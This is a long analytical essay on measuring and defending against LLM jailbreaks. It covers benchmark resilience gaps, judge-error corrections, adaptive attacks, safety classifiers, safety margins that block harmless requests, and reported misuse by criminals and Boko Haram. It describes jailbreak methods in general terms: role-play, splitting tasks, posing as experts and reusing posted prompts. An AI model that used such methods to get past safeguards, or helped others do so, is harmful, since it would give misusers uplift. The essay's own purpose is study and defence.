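The rates under attack are fairly similar across categories, so the gaps differ mostly because the baselines do. Models refused plain requests about violent crime and weapons most reliably, which left the attacks more refusals to overcome. The baselines also come from small samples. Each category has only 192 answers to plain requests (24 seeds across eight systems), so the 1.56% for violent crimes represents three answers.

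Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that put the request inside a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Attacks that changed the surface of the request, for example by encoding or perturbing the text, succeeded only 12.0% to 14.9% of the time. Small changes in spelling were enough to fool Perspective, the toxicity detector, in 2017, but they seem to be a poor guide to what gets past a current language model.

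The smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, although three models are too few to establish that smaller models are weaker. The overall gap was well below the 19.8 points in version 0.5, but the two versions used different models, seeds, attacks and judges, so the difference doesn't show that models have become safer.

### Why some systems did better under attack

According to MLCommons, all 39 models in version 0.5 did worse under attack than without it. In version 1.0, the three larger models that did better under attack were Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. If a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of plain requests and 6% of reworked ones, its Resilience Gap is −4 points, as if the jailbreaks had made it safer.

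The three models may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even a harmless request. Judging errors may also contribute, since the judge can overlook harm in an answer that is encoded or oddly formatted. Failure to understand the reworked requests is probably not the main reason, because the smaller models should have more trouble understanding them, yet had a large positive gap on average. Chance matters as well. Each model gave only 264 plain answers, so sampling alone could easily make a baseline near 11% about four points too high or too low.

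A tester could tell some of these apart by putting harmless requests in the same jailbreak template. If the cinema's chatbot gives a film's running time when people ask plainly, but refuses when the same question is in the template, it is reacting to the template. Maple and colleagues say they may test for this in future.

Other testers already penalize excessive refusal. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones of the same type. Refusals get more weight, but a model that refused everything would not rank first. The index includes a test of whether refusals hold under common attacks, and open-weight models are tested without separate safety classifiers, as a misuser could run them.

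### When the judge is wrong

All of these rates depend on the judge, and even a fairly good judge can distort them badly. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers under attack, of which 100 are unsafe. If the judge catches 90% of the unsafe answers but wrongly flags 8% of the safe ones, it flags 90 unsafe answers and 72 safe ones, or 162 in total. The measured attack success rate is then 16.2%, although the true rate is 10%.

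The false alarms outweigh the misses because there are nine times as many safe answers as unsafe ones. Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula. If α is the true rate of unsafe answers, TPR (the true-positive rate) is the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and FPR (the false-positive rate) is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags, then on average

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

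A tester who knows both error rates can solve this for α. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen devised in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from imperfect tests:

α = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

Here that gives (0.162 − 0.08) ÷ (0.90 − 0.08) = 0.10, the true rate. The tester has to estimate the error rates from human-labelled answers, which adds uncertainty. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge catches 90% of positive cases and wrongly flags 30% of negative ones, and the tester needs about 200 labelled answers to narrow the uncertainty to a range of ten percentage points.

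*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using the correction indiscriminately. The correction's variance grows in proportion to 1/(TPR − FPR)², so it becomes very unstable when the judge can barely tell safe answers from unsafe ones. The error rates must also apply to the answers being corrected.

The MLCommons results show why that last condition matters. On the human-labelled answers, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. With the same error rates throughout the benchmark, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of answers as unsafe, even if every answer had been safe. The measured unsafe-answer rates were 11.08% and 18.65%, and the correction turns the second into −42%, which is impossible. The judge must have wrongly flagged a far smaller share of safe answers in the main test than in the labelled set, but readers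 cannot work out that share from the published figures. Maple and colleagues caution against treating the unsafe-answer rates as precise.

A Resilience Gap is less sensitive to some kinds of judge error than a single rate is. If the judge has the same error rates with and without attack, the false alarms largely cancel, and the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. With the judge from the example, a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 8.2. But answers given under attack are often harder to judge. Suppose the judge wrongly flagged 8% of safe answers to plain requests and 12% of safe answers under attack. A model that was truly unsafe 10% of the time in both conditions would then score 16.2% without attack and 19.8% under attack, a gap of 3.6 points even though the attacks had no effect.

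Comparisons between models have the same problem. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two hypothetical systems that are both unsafe half the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The judge's errors raise one system's score to 60% and lower the other's to 46%. The researchers recommend that testers report the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack.

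*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on answers from four open-weight models and found that the judges did little better on average than guessing. In one comparison, an attack that generates many answers and picks out those a judge labels harmful went from the highest success rate to the lowest after correction for false alarms. Combining several judges did not solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes.

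The "coin flip" in the title probably exaggerates how bad judges are overall. People labelled only answers that an initial judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. But the flagged answers are the ones counted in an attack success rate, so there is still good reason to distrust large differences in success rate between attacks when nobody has checked them by hand.

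### One try or many

Even with a perfect judge, two attack success rates may measure different things. Some researchers count an attack as successful if its only try works, while others allow many tries and count the best one. If a single try works with probability p, and tries are independent, the chance that at least one of K tries works is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 independent tries succeeds is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because, in a published comparison, a new method had 392 answers to choose from for each request and an older method had only one. The new method scored 89% and the older one 31%.

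They also tested how well repetition works without a jailbreak. They sent each of the 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open-weight model, fifty times, and the judge flagged at least one answer for 83% of the requests. The study that wrote the requests had reported 31% for a single try, using somewhat different settings. Several elaborate jailbreaks in that study scored below 60% on the same model with about fifty tries, so they may have been less effective than repeating the plain request.

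A jailbreak that rarely works on one attempt against a current commercial model can still have a substantial chance of working over many attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a jailbreak seeking help with chemical weapons succeeds within one attempt. In November 2026, it was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance, fifty attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, however, and a developer may ban the account before one succeeds. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimates what a reliable jailbreak would cost the attacker instead of counting attempts.

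### Can red-teaming assure anyone of safety?

Feffer and colleagues doubted in 2024 that "red-teaming" was defined clearly enough to provide any assurance. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, had mentioned it eight times but defined it only as structured testing to find flaws in an AI system. The researchers examined six exercises, five by AI companies and one at the hacker conference DEF CON, and found little in common. Some testers looked for specific risks, such as threats to national security, while others looked for anything "harmful". Some were experts with plenty of time and access to models without safeguards, and others were crowdworkers or conference visitors with a time limit. The organizers published examples of the harmful behaviour they had found in only half of the cases, and no standard required them to.

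Feffer and colleagues think red-teaming can be useful, but they complain that companies and governments offer it as an answer to every worry about AI. They say this "verges on security theater", meaning a display that reassures people without protecting them. They propose questions that every exercise should answer, such as which version of the model is being tested, what threat the testers have in mind, what resources the testers have, what counts as success, and who will fix the problems.

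Rando and colleagues raise a deeper difficulty that better documentation would not resolve. They argue that researchers spent a decade on attacks against classifiers without fully solving even simple versions of the problem, and that language models make it harder. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers use another model to judge answers, and that model may be wrong. A defence that used the same judge as a filter would block every answer the judge considers harmful and receive a perfect score, even if the judge missed many harmful answers. Companies also update their models without notice, so later researchers may be unable to repeat a result.

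A strong test also needs strong attacks, and Rando and colleagues argue that these have become harder to find automatically. With an image classifier, following the gradient was usually enough to find the worst case. As of early 2025, the best attacks on language models often came from people, so a developer could not rely on a program to find the worst weakness.

The MLCommons benchmark addresses much of Feffer and colleagues' criticism. It names the models, defines an unsafe answer, publishes the judge's error rates, and specifies an attacker who can send one text message and see the reply. It leaves repairs to each model's developer, so it does not resolve Feffer and colleagues' questions about who will fix a weakness and how anyone will check the repair.

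The MLCommons benchmark answers only part of Rando and colleagues' argument. It defines "harmful" more precisely by scoring separately whether a model accepts a request and whether its reply gives practical help. Testing open-weight models means that a company cannot quietly change the model between tests, and keeping the judge's components secret makes it harder for a developer to build a defence around them. But the judge's errors are still above MLCommons's own target, and the benchmark uses only known attacks that don't adapt to the model's replies. It can therefore compare models on those attacks, but it cannot estimate how they would fare against an adaptive attacker.

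## Does finding attacks make safeguards stronger?

A developer who learns of a jailbreak can respond in three main ways: retrain the model to refuse it, train a safety classifier to recognize it and its variants, or change who can use the model and how closely users are monitored. These responses can make a model much harder to jailbreak, provided the developer invests in them and still controls the model. Even then, they usually make attacks rarer or more difficult without removing the underlying weakness, and they often also block harmless requests.

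### Retraining the model

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks against it, as Morris and colleagues did with their film-review classifier. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) expresses the aim as a formula with two nested parts. Adapted to text, it is

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ].

Here θ stands for the values the model learns, x for a text, y for its correct label, and S(x) for the set of altered texts the attacker may use. L is the loss, as in HotFlip, and E is the average over all texts. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the altered text with the highest loss. In the outer part, the developer chooses θ so that the loss on these worst cases is low on average.

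The small sentiment classifier from earlier illustrates this. It gives "dull" a weight of −2.0, "slow" −0.9 and "clever" +1.2, ignores other words, and adds 0.3 to the total. Suppose the correct label for "Dull but clever" is negative, and S contains only that review and "Slow but clever". The losses are 0.47 and 1.04, so the attacker chooses "Slow but clever", which the classifier labels positive. If the developer changes the weight of "slow" to −1.9, the altered review scores −0.4 instead of +0.6. Its loss falls to 0.51, and the classifier now labels both reviews in S negative.

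The attacker can still write "Plodding but clever". "Plodding" was not in S, so the classifier still ignores it and gives the review a clearly positive score of +1.5. The retraining also makes the classifier misclassify "Slow but clever" when someone sincerely writes it as mild praise.

In general, if the worst-case loss is close to zero for every text, no alteration in S can fool the model. This guarantee doesn't cover alterations outside S. The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same point about adding adversarial examples to the training data. Even within S, the guarantee requires finding the worst alteration, and a developer who can't check quadrillions of synonym swaps has to train on whatever a search finds. For a language model, S would have to include every prompt that might draw out a harmful answer, and nobody knows how to list them all.

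In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, three of which involved training models on known attacks. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

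The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of old attacks, or general search methods with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used a large computing budget. Against two defences that emphasize the user's real instructions, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and adapted ones more than 95%. The researchers also checked the successful attacks by hand, so a faulty judge does not explain the result.

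However, Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken at all, and deliberately did not measure how much effort it took. A defence that made jailbreaking take a hundred times more effort would still count as broken, although it might stop most people who try. They also tested each defence alone, whereas companies usually combine several. An essay on ICLR Blogposts, a site linked to a machine-learning conference, accepts that systems are becoming more robust in practice, but credits most of the progress to closed systems with many components. It argues that patching a particular attack leaves the underlying weakness in place, so a slightly altered version will often work.

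### Training a safety classifier

The best-documented of these added components are the safety classifiers that Anthropic builds around its Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and block. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model used this list to write thousands of example requests and answers, which the researchers had translated, paraphrased and reworked in the style of known jailbreaks. They also gave a model descriptions of these jailbreak techniques and asked it to invent new attacks.

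Research on attacks therefore directly helps improve this kind of safeguard. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifiers generally improved when trained on more examples and more ways of disguising them, which suggests that defenders benefit from a varied collection of attacks.

The paper describes two systems, and combining the best results of each would be misleading. One was a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited outside testers to find a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for one. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (plausibly between about 3,200 and 7,400). None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give.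 But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, so it was far too strict to release.

The other system was practical, but its test was easier. It blocked more than 95% of automatically generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It increased the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

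In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude with these classifiers for a week. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did after that, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The challenge was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader showed participants when an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Even so, people who could adapt their attacks got past the system in less than a week, although it had blocked 95% of generated attacks.

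In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used attacks on the older design to improve it. That design had one classifier for requests and another for answers, and further testing found attacks that exploited this separation. Some scattered a harmful request through innocent material, and others made the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless on its own. The researchers therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request.

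This worked better but took 50% more compute, so they added a lightweight check that screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In the final version, this check is a probe, a simple formula applied to internal values that the guarded model has already calculated. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The table shows the results for each stage. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

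| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Found per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused (%) | Added computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038 | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036 | 27.8 |
| Final version, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

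The reduction in computing is large and clear, but the improvement in robustness is less certain because the counts of high-risk jailbreaks are so small. If the final version were no better than the older design, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The rewards, the questions and the models that the classifiers guarded also changed between tests.

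Testers spent 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. The paid testers also found none in the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether testing finds a universal jailbreak therefore depends heavily on who does the testing.

Despite these doubts, the redesign is good evidence that finding attacks can improve a safeguard. It addressed weaknesses that testers had found and made the system cheaper to run without bringing back the prototype's mass refusals. Staff at FAR.AI, an outside research group, also found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4 and worked with both companies to reduce the risks, according to the group's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025).

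### Blocking a class of attacks from one example

A jailbreak can spread in hours, long before a developer can redesign a classifier, which takes months. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, asked whether a developer could instead block a whole class of attacks after seeing one example. For each of six known attack strategies, they gave a language model one successful jailbreak and had it write up to 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. They then trained a classifier on the imitations and on harmless requests to screen what users type.

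Training the classifier on the original examples and their imitations reduced the success rate of new attacks from the same classes by a factor of more than 240. For modified versions of each strategy, such as the same kind of attack with a different encoding, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 15. Across both kinds of test, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the classifier trained only on the original examples, and 1.3% of the time when it also trained on the full set of imitations.

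Refusals of harmless requests barely rose, but this may be partly because Peng and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on harmless requests from the same collection. A bigger limitation is that they chose the modified attacks in advance. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew how the system responds might design attacks to exploit it.

The approach also assumes that the developer sees an attack before it does much harm. This is reasonable for scam emails, where each success does limited damage and the developer can learn from the first few, but less so when a single answer could contribute to a catastrophe. Peng and colleagues say rapid response alone may not be enough in such cases.

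### Changing access and monitoring

Monitoring can help even if the classifier stays the same, because it can limit an attacker's attempts. A jailbreak with a 1.4% success rate has about an even chance of working at least once in fifty independent attempts, but if the company bans the user after five, the chance is 7%. After its public challenge, Anthropic suggested that it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers, and update the classifiers if those users have found a weakness. Bans work less well against people who can easily open new accounts.

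A company can also apply different safeguards to different users. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 with strong safeguards, while a few trusted partners working on defensive cybersecurity got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. This lets the company block a dual-use task for most people while still allowing it for some who need it, but it also makes the company responsible for deciding whom to trust.

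### The safety margin

Fable 5's safeguards deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin". The cinema's chatbot could have one too, by refusing every question about the last half-hour of a film. It would refuse to tell a parent whether the final scene has flashing lights, but someone who found a slightly cleverer way to ask about the ending would be less likely to get an answer. If a jailbreak only slightly shifts the boundary of what is blocked, the attacker gets answers to requests in the margin but not to the dangerous ones beyond it.

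Soon after Fable 5's release, researchers at Amazon got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, which it lifted on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic does not say how many more.

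When harmful requests are rare, even a small increase in the false-alarm rate can block many more harmless ones. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000,000 requests are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones will stop 95 harmful requests and block about 5,000 harmless ones. If its maker makes it stricter, so that it catches 99% and wrongly flags 2%, it will stop 99 harmful requests and block about 20,000 harmless ones. Stopping four more harmful requests means blocking about 15,000 more harmless ones, or about 3,750 for each.

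Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious the harm is and how common harmful requests are. Blocking 3,750 people's ordinary questions might be reasonable to stop one serious attempt to make a biological weapon, but not to stop one rude limerick. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful instead of 100, stopping each additional harmful one would mean blocking only about 37 harmless ones.

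The example also understates how much a wider margin helps against someone who keeps trying. If each rewording of a request had an independent chance of getting through, at least one of twenty attempts would get through 64% of the time against the first setting and 18% of the time against the stricter one.

In the Fable 5 case, the repair probably had little direct benefit. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, which receives the requests that Fable 5 blocks. The repair mainly kept attackers further from Fable 5's more dangerous abilities, which Anthropic says the technique had not reached.

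A wide margin can also make a model harder to study. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

A developer can sometimes narrow the margin later without letting many more harmful requests through, if the classifier gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that the company rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it, so that about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. Most of the benefit went to people with everyday health and education questions. The classifier still blocks professional work in fields such as virology,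 where harmless and harmful requests can look almost identical.

### Uneven safeguards

By 2026, some developers had much stronger safeguards than others. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models for FAR.AI in July. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 that an experienced red-teamer chose. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

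| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. The $14,000 figure in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is a statistical lower bound for the two models that withstood the attacks, and these models may have no universal jailbreak of this kind. Judge errors are unlikely to explain the gap. In a check against human labels, the automated judge counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, though it missed 23.6% of successful ones.

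The more important limitation is that Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks. They left out adaptive methods, which keep adjusting an attack according to the model's responses, because these were too expensive to run at this scale. Adaptive methods can be especially effective against well-defended models, so the results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do not show that either would withstand them. Timm and colleagues say that passing their test does not guarantee security, but that failing it shows a developer has not adopted defences its competitors already use.

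This suggests that the weaker models' developers did not lack information about attacks. The building blocks were largely public, and so were descriptions of suitable defences. Timm and colleagues attribute the stronger results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which Anthropic and OpenAI had both deployed by July 2025. Improvements can also be narrow. The expert-chosen attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had as many or more in every other area.

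Results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also suggest that investment is the explanation. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, though the institute had still jailbroken every system it tested. More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak than less capable ones, so developers cannot expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

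Seven hours is an obstacle for a casual misuser, but it may not be for an organized group. Someone who gives up on a well-defended model can switch to a less protected one with similar abilities. One company's repairs may therefore do little to reduce overall misuse until its competitors make similar ones.

### Can a developer repair every flaw?

Some flaws, such as programming errors, are easy to fix completely. During the test of Anthropic's prototype, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let users see a little more text after the classifier had flagged an answer. When a jailbreak exploits what a model has learned, retraining makes the jailbreak less likely to work, but doesn't guarantee that variations of it will fail.

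The developer of an open-weight model may be unable to repair either kind. A company that runs a model on its own computers can quickly update it for every user. But people who download an open-weight model have their own copies, which work without any contact with the developer. The developer can publish a safer version, but cannot make anyone install it or delete the old one. The developer also cannot make users run a separate safety classifier, ban an account, or see what people are asking.

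People who download a model can also undo its refusal training. *Illusory Safety* (2025), a FAR.AI study, describes how further training can make open-weight models comply with harmful requests. It found similar vulnerabilities in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that customers could train through the companies' own services. Those companies can restrict or withdraw the service, but nobody can recall a model that has already been downloaded.

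DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, did not use its chance to block a publicly shared jailbreak before releasing its next model. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, took a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 and tried it on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The newer model refused every harmful request in plain form but answered all of them when the old jailbreak was added unchanged, which took about fifteen minutes. With the jailbreak, its answers to biology, chemistry and coding questions were nearly as good as usual.

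In the MLCommons benchmark, the same model had done better under attack than when it was not attacked. The two tests do not contradict each other, because they used different requests and attacks. But they show that relying on an average is dangerous, since an average over eleven attacks can look good even if a twelfth attack succeeds every time.

Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's own online service. The company could still block this jailbreak there, but not in copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

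## Who misuses these techniques, and does published research help them?

A jailbreak that worked on two generations of DeepSeek's models was publicly available on social media, but this doesn't show that anyone used it to cause harm. For evidence of harm, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, point to Russian cybercriminals and the terrorist group Boko Haram, which reportedly trains its members in jailbreaking. They argue that researchers urgently need better ways to report jailbreaks to AI companies.

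People often conflate three claims about misuse: that misusers get past safeguards, that this gives them uplift, and that published research taught them how. Suppose someone gets a film's ending out of a cinema's chatbot and posts it online. An investigator could check the chatbot's logs to see whether it refused a plain question and then answered a reworded one. A refusal followed by an answer would establish that the person got past a safeguard, but there was no uplift if the ending was already on a fan site. To show that research helped, the investigator would need evidence such as wording copied from a paper or the person's own account. Even then, the person might have thought of the same trick without the paper.

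### Cases from the companies' reports

Most of the public evidence comes from AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned. The most detailed report is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. The table compares some of its cases with one from Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) and an older Google case that Fortune (2025) described.

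| Actor and aim | Outcome | Method | Stated origin of the method | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian developer building spyware and phishing pages | Working tools, but no live operations seen on Claude | Splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces | None | Anthropic |
| Chinese security bodies monitoring dissidents | Daily briefings, and guidance naming ten citizens to "control" | Asking again after a refusal, and role-play | An in-house manual, for the role-play | Anthropic |
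| Engineers in Yemen developing guided weapons | A rocket test that apparently failed | Hiding the purpose and splitting the work | None | Anthropic |
| French-speaking activist stealing European political data | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets | Stolen access keys and automated agents | Public attack software, for the agents | Anthropic |
| State-linked hackers looking for flaws in routers | Success not stated | Posing as security experts | None | Google |
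| Group seeking code to overload websites | Gemini's safeguards restricted the answers | Copied jailbreak prompts | Publicly available prompts | Fortune |

These cases leave little doubt that people who misuse language models get past safeguards. Claude refused nine out of ten of the Iranian developer's openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into smaller tasks.

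Some misuse needs no jailbreak. Anthropic found a Chinese company running dating apps on which more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar scam, in which a fake dating agency targeted young men in Indonesia. OpenAI banned the accounts behind it.

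How much uplift the evidence shows depends on what AI-assisted misuse is compared with. Anthropic asks how much faster, wider or deeper an operation went with AI than it would have gone without it. By that standard the French-speaking activist gained a great deal, because one person ran a campaign that would previously have needed a team. Uplift is harder to show when Claude is compared with other available tools, because getting past its safeguards adds little if another model will do the job. Anthropic found, for example, a platform for virologists that sent the requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model.

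Safeguards can also limit the help someone gets from a model without stopping them entirely. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals used Claude for weeks, but Anthropic's classifiers blocked the riskiest work on its stronger models. The researcher used two weaker models instead, and Anthropic judged that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help. Anthropic does not claim that the researcher meant harm.

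No jailbreak in the table is attributed to an academic paper. Ready-made material appears more often, such as the activist's attack software. Google also saw hackers experimenting with a public add-on for Claude that contains more than 85,000 past software vulnerabilities. This is evidence that misusers reuse public security work, but the add-on helps a model find flaws in software and did not come from jailbreak research.

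### The Boko Haram claim

The claim about Boko Haram comes from a July 2026 study by Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge. She conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the group's two factions, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Former members of one faction described foreign trainers who came in person between 2023 and 2025, provided laptops, and showed commanders how to prompt and jailbreak chatbots. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. Members of the rival faction said they were trained through other jihadist contacts.

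This is fairly strong evidence that the training happened, since people from both factions described it and Juelich had studied the group for almost a decade. Juelich also writes, in a passage ADF Magazine quotes, that users "successfully circumvented some safeguards", and Arise News' *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks* says they disguised dangerous requests as legitimate projects. The evidence for these claims about safeguards is weaker, because interviews rely on memory and, without chat logs, nobody can check what the users asked or whether a plain request would have worked.

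According to *New York Times* extracts collected by skybrian, the counterterrorism organization Tech Against Terrorism gave more than two dozen leading models thousands of prompts based on real terrorism cases. The models fully refused only 57% of the time. They declined about 80% of the prompts about explosives, but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons.

The former members credited AI with better-coordinated attacks by smaller units and with bombs that caused fewer casualties in their own ranks, according to ASIS International. One told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). This account of uplift is believable, but it doesn't separate the chatbots' contribution from that of experienced foreign trainers. Juelich found that knowledge of AI was spreading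 along the same routes that had long carried weapons skills and drone knowledge between armed groups.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe Boko Haram's training accurately. They add that some former members were willing to use chemical or biological weapons, and that jailbroken models may already be able to help with this. That willingness is evidence of intent, but the interviews do not show that a chatbot gave the group the ability to use such weapons. Trainers taught the group the techniques, but it is unknown where the trainers learned them.

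### The Russian cybercriminals

The claim that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks is harder to trace because at least three published cases could fit it. The closest match is probably a fraudster known as "bandcampro", whom the security company Trend Micro investigated. According to Security Boulevard's *Jailbroken Gemini AI Model Supercharged Russian-Speaker's Fraud Campaign* (2026), this person targeted Donald Trump's supporters and followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. The fraudster worked mostly by hand from 2021 to 2025, then used a jailbroken Gemini model to expand the operation.

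The years of manual work are an unusually good baseline for judging uplift. The model seems to have made the work easier, but it did not obviously make the fraud profitable. Rankiteo's summary of the case, *Google*, says investigators confirmed only one emptied cryptocurrency wallet.

Another candidate is a set of ChatGPT accounts whose users were trying to develop malware. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) says the company banned the accounts and linked them to Russian-speaking criminal groups, partly because the users had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for those groups. The third is a Russian-speaking hacker called "Trim", who began publishing jailbreak guides in March 2026 and by July was selling an attack tool that used jailbroken models, according to the security company Aviatrix.

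These cases support the basic claim, though "Russian-speaking" does not necessarily mean Russian and two of the three cases involve one person. Trim's guides also show that criminals can learn from other criminals. Group-IB, another security company, found jailbreak services sold on dark web forums for $50 to $200 a month. A week after the release of Claude Fable 5, ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) reported that forum users were discussing supposed jailbreaks for it. Some of these products may not work, since the sellers are criminals, and some may be repackaged research, which would make no difference to a buyer.

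### Simple reframing or optimised text?

Academic papers study two broad kinds of jailbreak. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) contrasts human-style methods, such as role-play, emotional appeals and spreading a request over several messages, with algorithms that search for effective text, as HotFlip did against classifiers. With white-box access, the algorithms usually work better.

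Misusers in the documented cases mostly resemble the first group. They invent an expert, hide the purpose or divide up the task, and Google describes the invented experts as "a simple form of prompt injection". Some evidence also comes from outside the AI companies. SecuriTricks' *How attackers are jailbreaking LLMs with CTF framing* (2026) describes several independent operators who presented their requests as legitimate security research. The models included parts of this cover story in the attack code they wrote, so defenders could see it in the attacks.

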